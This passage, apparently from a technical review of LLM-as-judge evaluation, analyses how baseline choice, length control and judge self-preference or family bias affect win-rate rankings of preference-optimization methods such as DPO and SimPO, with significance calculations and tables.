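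They then ranked 20 models with GPT-4 Turbo as judge, using each model in turn as the baseline. Only 20% of the models kept the same rank in all 20 lists. Averaging over all the questions removed the cycles, but the win rates still did not fit a single scale. For example, GPT-4 Turbo tied with GPT-4o but beat Claude 3 Opus 72% of the time, compared with 68% for GPT-4o. The researchers attribute the unstable rankings to the judge's inconsistency. The example of models A and B shows that averaging over prompts can also produce such mismatches with a perfectly consistent judge, so the changes in rank overstate the effect of the judge's inconsistency.

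### How a weak baseline hides differences

In the summarization test by Gorbatovski and colleagues, GPT-4o compared each model's summaries of 500 Reddit posts with the dataset's own. The supervised checkpoint won 35.6% of comparisons, and seven of the eight preference methods won more than 90%.

A win rate of $p$ on $n$ prompts has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, which is 1.25 points at 91.4% and 500 prompts. The difference between two such scores has a standard error of about 1.8 points, so it must reach roughly 3.5 points to be significant at the usual 5% level. The seven methods' scores span only 2.4 points, so none of the differences between them is significant. ASFT, the eighth method, scored 87.2%.

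| Method | Win rate | Lead over ASFT | Lead in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| APO-Zero | 92.6% | 5.4 | 2.8 |
| NCA | 91.8% | 4.6 | 2.4 |
| SimPO | 91.6% | 4.4 | 2.3 |
| IPO | 91.4% | 4.2 | 2.2 |
| Cal-DPO | 91.4% | 4.2 | 2.2 |
| DPO | 91.2% | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| ORPO | 90.2% | 3.0 | 1.5 |

Tested one at a time, six of the leads over ASFT are statistically significant. But eight methods make 28 pairs, and after correcting for that many tests, a lead must be about 3.1 standard errors to count as significant, which no method reaches. The gain of more than 50 points over the supervised checkpoint is beyond doubt. ASFT is probably worse than the best methods, and the order of the other seven is unknown. Since every method summarized the same posts, a paired test on the individual verdicts might show differences between some of them, but the published totals are not enough to run one.

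The weak baseline is part of the problem. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a small improvement in reward raises the win rate $p$ in proportion to $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 at a 50% win rate but only 0.08 at 91%. APO-Zero's lead over ORPO corresponds to a reward difference of about 0.31. Against a baseline that the two models beat half the time on average, the same difference would produce a gap of 7.7 points instead of 2.4. The sampling error would also grow, but by less, so the gap would rise from 1.4 standard errors to 2.4.

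This could also explain why Gorbatovski and colleagues reported that pairwise and pointwise losses differ only on tasks of intermediate difficulty. Their easy task is this one, where win rates are near 91%. Their hard task is UltraFeedback training with the 3-billion-parameter model, where AlpacaEval 2 scores are near 11%. The two kinds of loss differed with the 8-billion-parameter model, where most scores were in the 20s. Compression of scores near 0% and 100% would produce the same pattern even if the losses differed equally in all three cases. Judging the methods' summaries directly against each other would help distinguish these explanations.

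### Why middling baselines rank models best

Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, measured how much a ranking depends on its baseline, which they call the anchor. They used responses from 22 models, including o3, GPT-4.5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemma 3 27B, to the 750 prompts of Arena-Hard v2.0. Five open models each judged all 231 pairs of models on every prompt, for a total of 866,250 comparisons.

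They used these comparisons to build one ranking from all the pairs and 22 more that each used only the comparisons with one baseline. They measured agreement with Kendall's $\tau$, which is $1 - 2D/231$ when two rankings order $D$ of the 231 pairs differently. The table converts their $\tau$ values back into numbers of pairs. The last column gives the range of $\tau$ between the single-baseline rankings and the human ranking from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between anonymous answers.

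| Judge | Pairs misordered, best baseline | Pairs misordered, o3 as baseline | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 5 | 21 | 0.32 to 0.58 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 6 | 39 | 0.31 to 0.59 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 5 | 27 | 0.20 to 0.50 |
| Qwen3 235B | 4 | 23 | 0.30 to 0.51 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4 | 21 | 0.26 to 0.42 |

The choice of baseline mattered about as much as the choice of judge. When all pairs were compared, switching from the worst judge to the best raised agreement with people by 0.18. Switching from the worst baseline to the best raised it by 0.16 to 0.30, depending on the judge. These figures come from the paper's detailed tables, and its summary table gives slightly different ranges. Picking the best and worst of 22 baselines after seeing the results exaggerates the spread, but o3 was the worst baseline for all five judges on both measures, which is very unlikely to be chance.

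With DeepSeek-V3 as judge, o3 was also the strongest model. The second-worst baseline was Llama 4 Maverick, one of the weakest models, and the best was Gemma 3 27B, from the middle of the ranking. A prompt helps to order two models only if they get different verdicts against the baseline. If a share $q$ of the models beat the baseline on a prompt and the rest lose, about $2q(1-q)$ of the pairs get different verdicts. That is half the pairs when $q$ is 0.5, 18% when it is 0.1, and none when every model loses. o3 beat all the other models on about 500 of the 750 prompts, so those prompts contributed almost nothing to the ranking when o3 was the baseline.

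The judges also distinguished slight wins from clear ones, which makes more verdicts differ. Even so, only 45% of the verdict pairs were informative with o3 as the baseline, compared with 61% for o3 Mini, the most informative baseline. More informative baselines generally gave rankings closer to the ranking from all pairs ($R^2 = 0.59$).

Uninformative prompts also raise the number of prompts a benchmark needs. Suppose one model beats another on 55% of the prompts that separate them. Detecting this with 80% power in a one-sided test at the 5% level takes 617 informative prompts. At o3 Mini's rate of informative prompts, that means 1,012 prompts in total, and at o3's rate 1,372. Arena-Hard v2.0 has 750, and AlpacaEval has 805. Accounting for the size of each win lowers the requirement to about 930 at an average rate, still more than either benchmark has.

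The study repeated the test on AlpacaEval's questions with 11 models and DeepSeek-V3 as judge. Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen2 72B were the best baselines, each leading to only one of the 55 pairs of models being ranked in the wrong order. Six pairs were in the wrong order when the baseline was the preview version of GPT-4 Turbo, which is apparently the baseline in AlpacaEval 2. Only Falcon 40B, a much older model, did worse.

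"Middling" here means middling among the models being compared. A baseline that suits a leaderboard of commercial systems may be far too strong for comparing 7-billion-parameter models trained with different losses.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues advise against using an outside baseline when there are only two or three models. With $N$ prompts, comparing three models with each other takes $3N$ judgments, the same as comparing each with an outside baseline. Comparing two models directly takes $N$ judgments, half as many as using a baseline. If DPO and SimPO are tested from one supervised checkpoint, there are three models, counting the checkpoint. Comparing them directly measures SimPO's lead over DPO and each method's gain over the checkpoint, with the same number of judgments as three AlpacaEval scores.

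If a new method modifies an existing one, the study recommends using the newly trained model as the baseline and drawing no conclusions about pairs that don't include it. With four or more models, researchers can still judge only the pairs that matter to their claims. When a full ranking is necessary, the study recommends choosing a middling baseline, checking in a trial run that it is informative, and reporting the informativeness rate. Ten prompts were usually enough to identify the worst baselines.

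Xu and colleagues prefer to compare every pair of models and fit Bradley–Terry scores to the results. On their 20 models, this raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.950 to 0.964. They also describe a tournament that places each new model in a list of $M$ models using about $\log_2 M$ comparisons, with almost no loss of accuracy.

### Adjusting for length

The length-controlled win rate also depends on the baseline. *RainbowPO* (2024) explains that AlpacaEval 2 fits a logistic regression that predicts the judge's preference from the question, the model, and the difference in length between the model's answer and the baseline's. The benchmark then removes the length term and averages the predicted preferences. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) introduced the measure, which raised the leaderboard's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.93 to 0.98.

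Controlling for length can reverse a ranking. In the SimPO paper's Mistral Instruct setup, CPO's long answers put it ahead of DPO on raw win rate, but it falls behind after length control. The adjustment doesn't completely remove the effect of length, however. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) asked a single model for answers of different lengths, and the model's length-controlled win rate ranged from 23% to 29%.

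### When the judge's relatives made the training data

The same model family can write the chosen responses, label the training pairs and judge the finished models. In the SimPO paper's Base setups, GPT-4 labelled the pairs and wrote some of the responses. GPT-4 Turbo wrote AlpacaEval 2's baseline responses and judged the finished models against them. GPT-4 neither wrote nor labelled the Instruct pairs, so the Base and Instruct setups also differ in how closely the judge is related to the training data.

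These overlaps can bias a score in opposite directions. A judge that favours its own writing lowers every trained model's win rate when it also wrote the baseline responses, while a judge that favours models trained on its own writing or labels raises those models' win rates.

Recent studies agree more on whether judges favour their own answers than on whether they favour answers from their own model family. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of answers to medical questions, found that every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did. Hiding the models' names removed only about 8% of the bias.

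A Qwen judge may prefer Qwen's answers because they are better, so measuring favouritism within model families requires separating it from quality. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had judges from four families make 9,312 comparisons of answers from the same four families. No judge saw its own answers. For each family, the researchers compared the support its answers received from its own judge with the support they received from the other three.

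| Family that wrote the answers | Support from its own family's judge | Support from the other judges | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 |
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 |

A cruder measure subtracts each judge's support for the other families from its support for its own. It gives 16 points for Qwen and slightly below zero for Yi, mostly because Qwen's answers were the best and Yi's the worst. The corrected average is 6.7 points. The median gap between adjacent models in AlpacaEval 2's top ten was 1.09 points, so a 6.7-point bias could easily change a ranking.

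Familiar wording seems to explain much of the judges' bias toward answers from their own model family. The judges assigned each token in those answers about twice the probability of a token in another family's answers, and accounting for this reduced the estimated bias by 61%.

Other studies found less bias. *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used a similar correction and found that judges added 3.8 points for Gemma and 2.6 for Llama but subtracted 2.8 for Qwen. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found no significant family preference after adjusting for human scores and the other judges' assessments. The size of the bias therefore seems to depend on the judges and the task, so subtracting a standard 6.7 points from a published score isn't justified.

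*Preference Leakage* (2025) provides the closest evidence for preference training. Li, Sun and colleagues had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 UltraFeedback prompts, then fine-tuned a separate copy of a pretrained base model on each set of answers. The three source models then judged the fine-tuned models against one another on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.

The leakage score compares a student's win rate when its own teacher is the judge with the average of that rate and the rate from the rival teacher. The score is the difference as a percentage of the average. If GPT-4o gives its own student 62% and Gemini gives the same student 38%, the average is 50%, and GPT-4o's rate is 12 points higher, or 24% of the average. The published score averages this over both students. For Mistral 7B students of GPT-4o and Gemini, it was 23.6%, so the two judges disagreed by about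 as much as in this example. For students of GPT-4o and Llama, it was close to zero.

Related judges also showed some bias. The score was 8.9% when GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro judged the students of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash, and 2.8% when the judges were older models from the same families.

The score was only 5.2% when Li and colleagues trained with DPO instead of supervised fine-tuning. They attribute this to the pairwise loss, but the judge's role in the data had also changed. GPT-4o and Gemini wrote every response the students imitated in the supervised runs, but only picked the better of two responses in the DPO runs. The result suggests that a judge is less biased when it has only labelled the training responses than when it has written them. It doesn't show how much bias DPO would produce if the judge had written the chosen responses.

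In a loss comparison, every method learns from the same pairs, so much of this bias should cancel. Some may remain, because losses with an imitation term, such as ORPO's and CPO's, could copy more of the author's style than DPO does. Style does affect the judges' scores. In a later test by Li and colleagues, rewriting the answers to neutralize their style cut the leakage between GPT-4o's and Gemini's students from 17.5% to 9.0%. Recipe comparisons are more vulnerable to the bias, since one recipe may use GPT-4's answers and another the model's own. Rescoring the same outputs with a judge unrelated to either recipe's data would show whether the winner depends on the judge's relation to that data.
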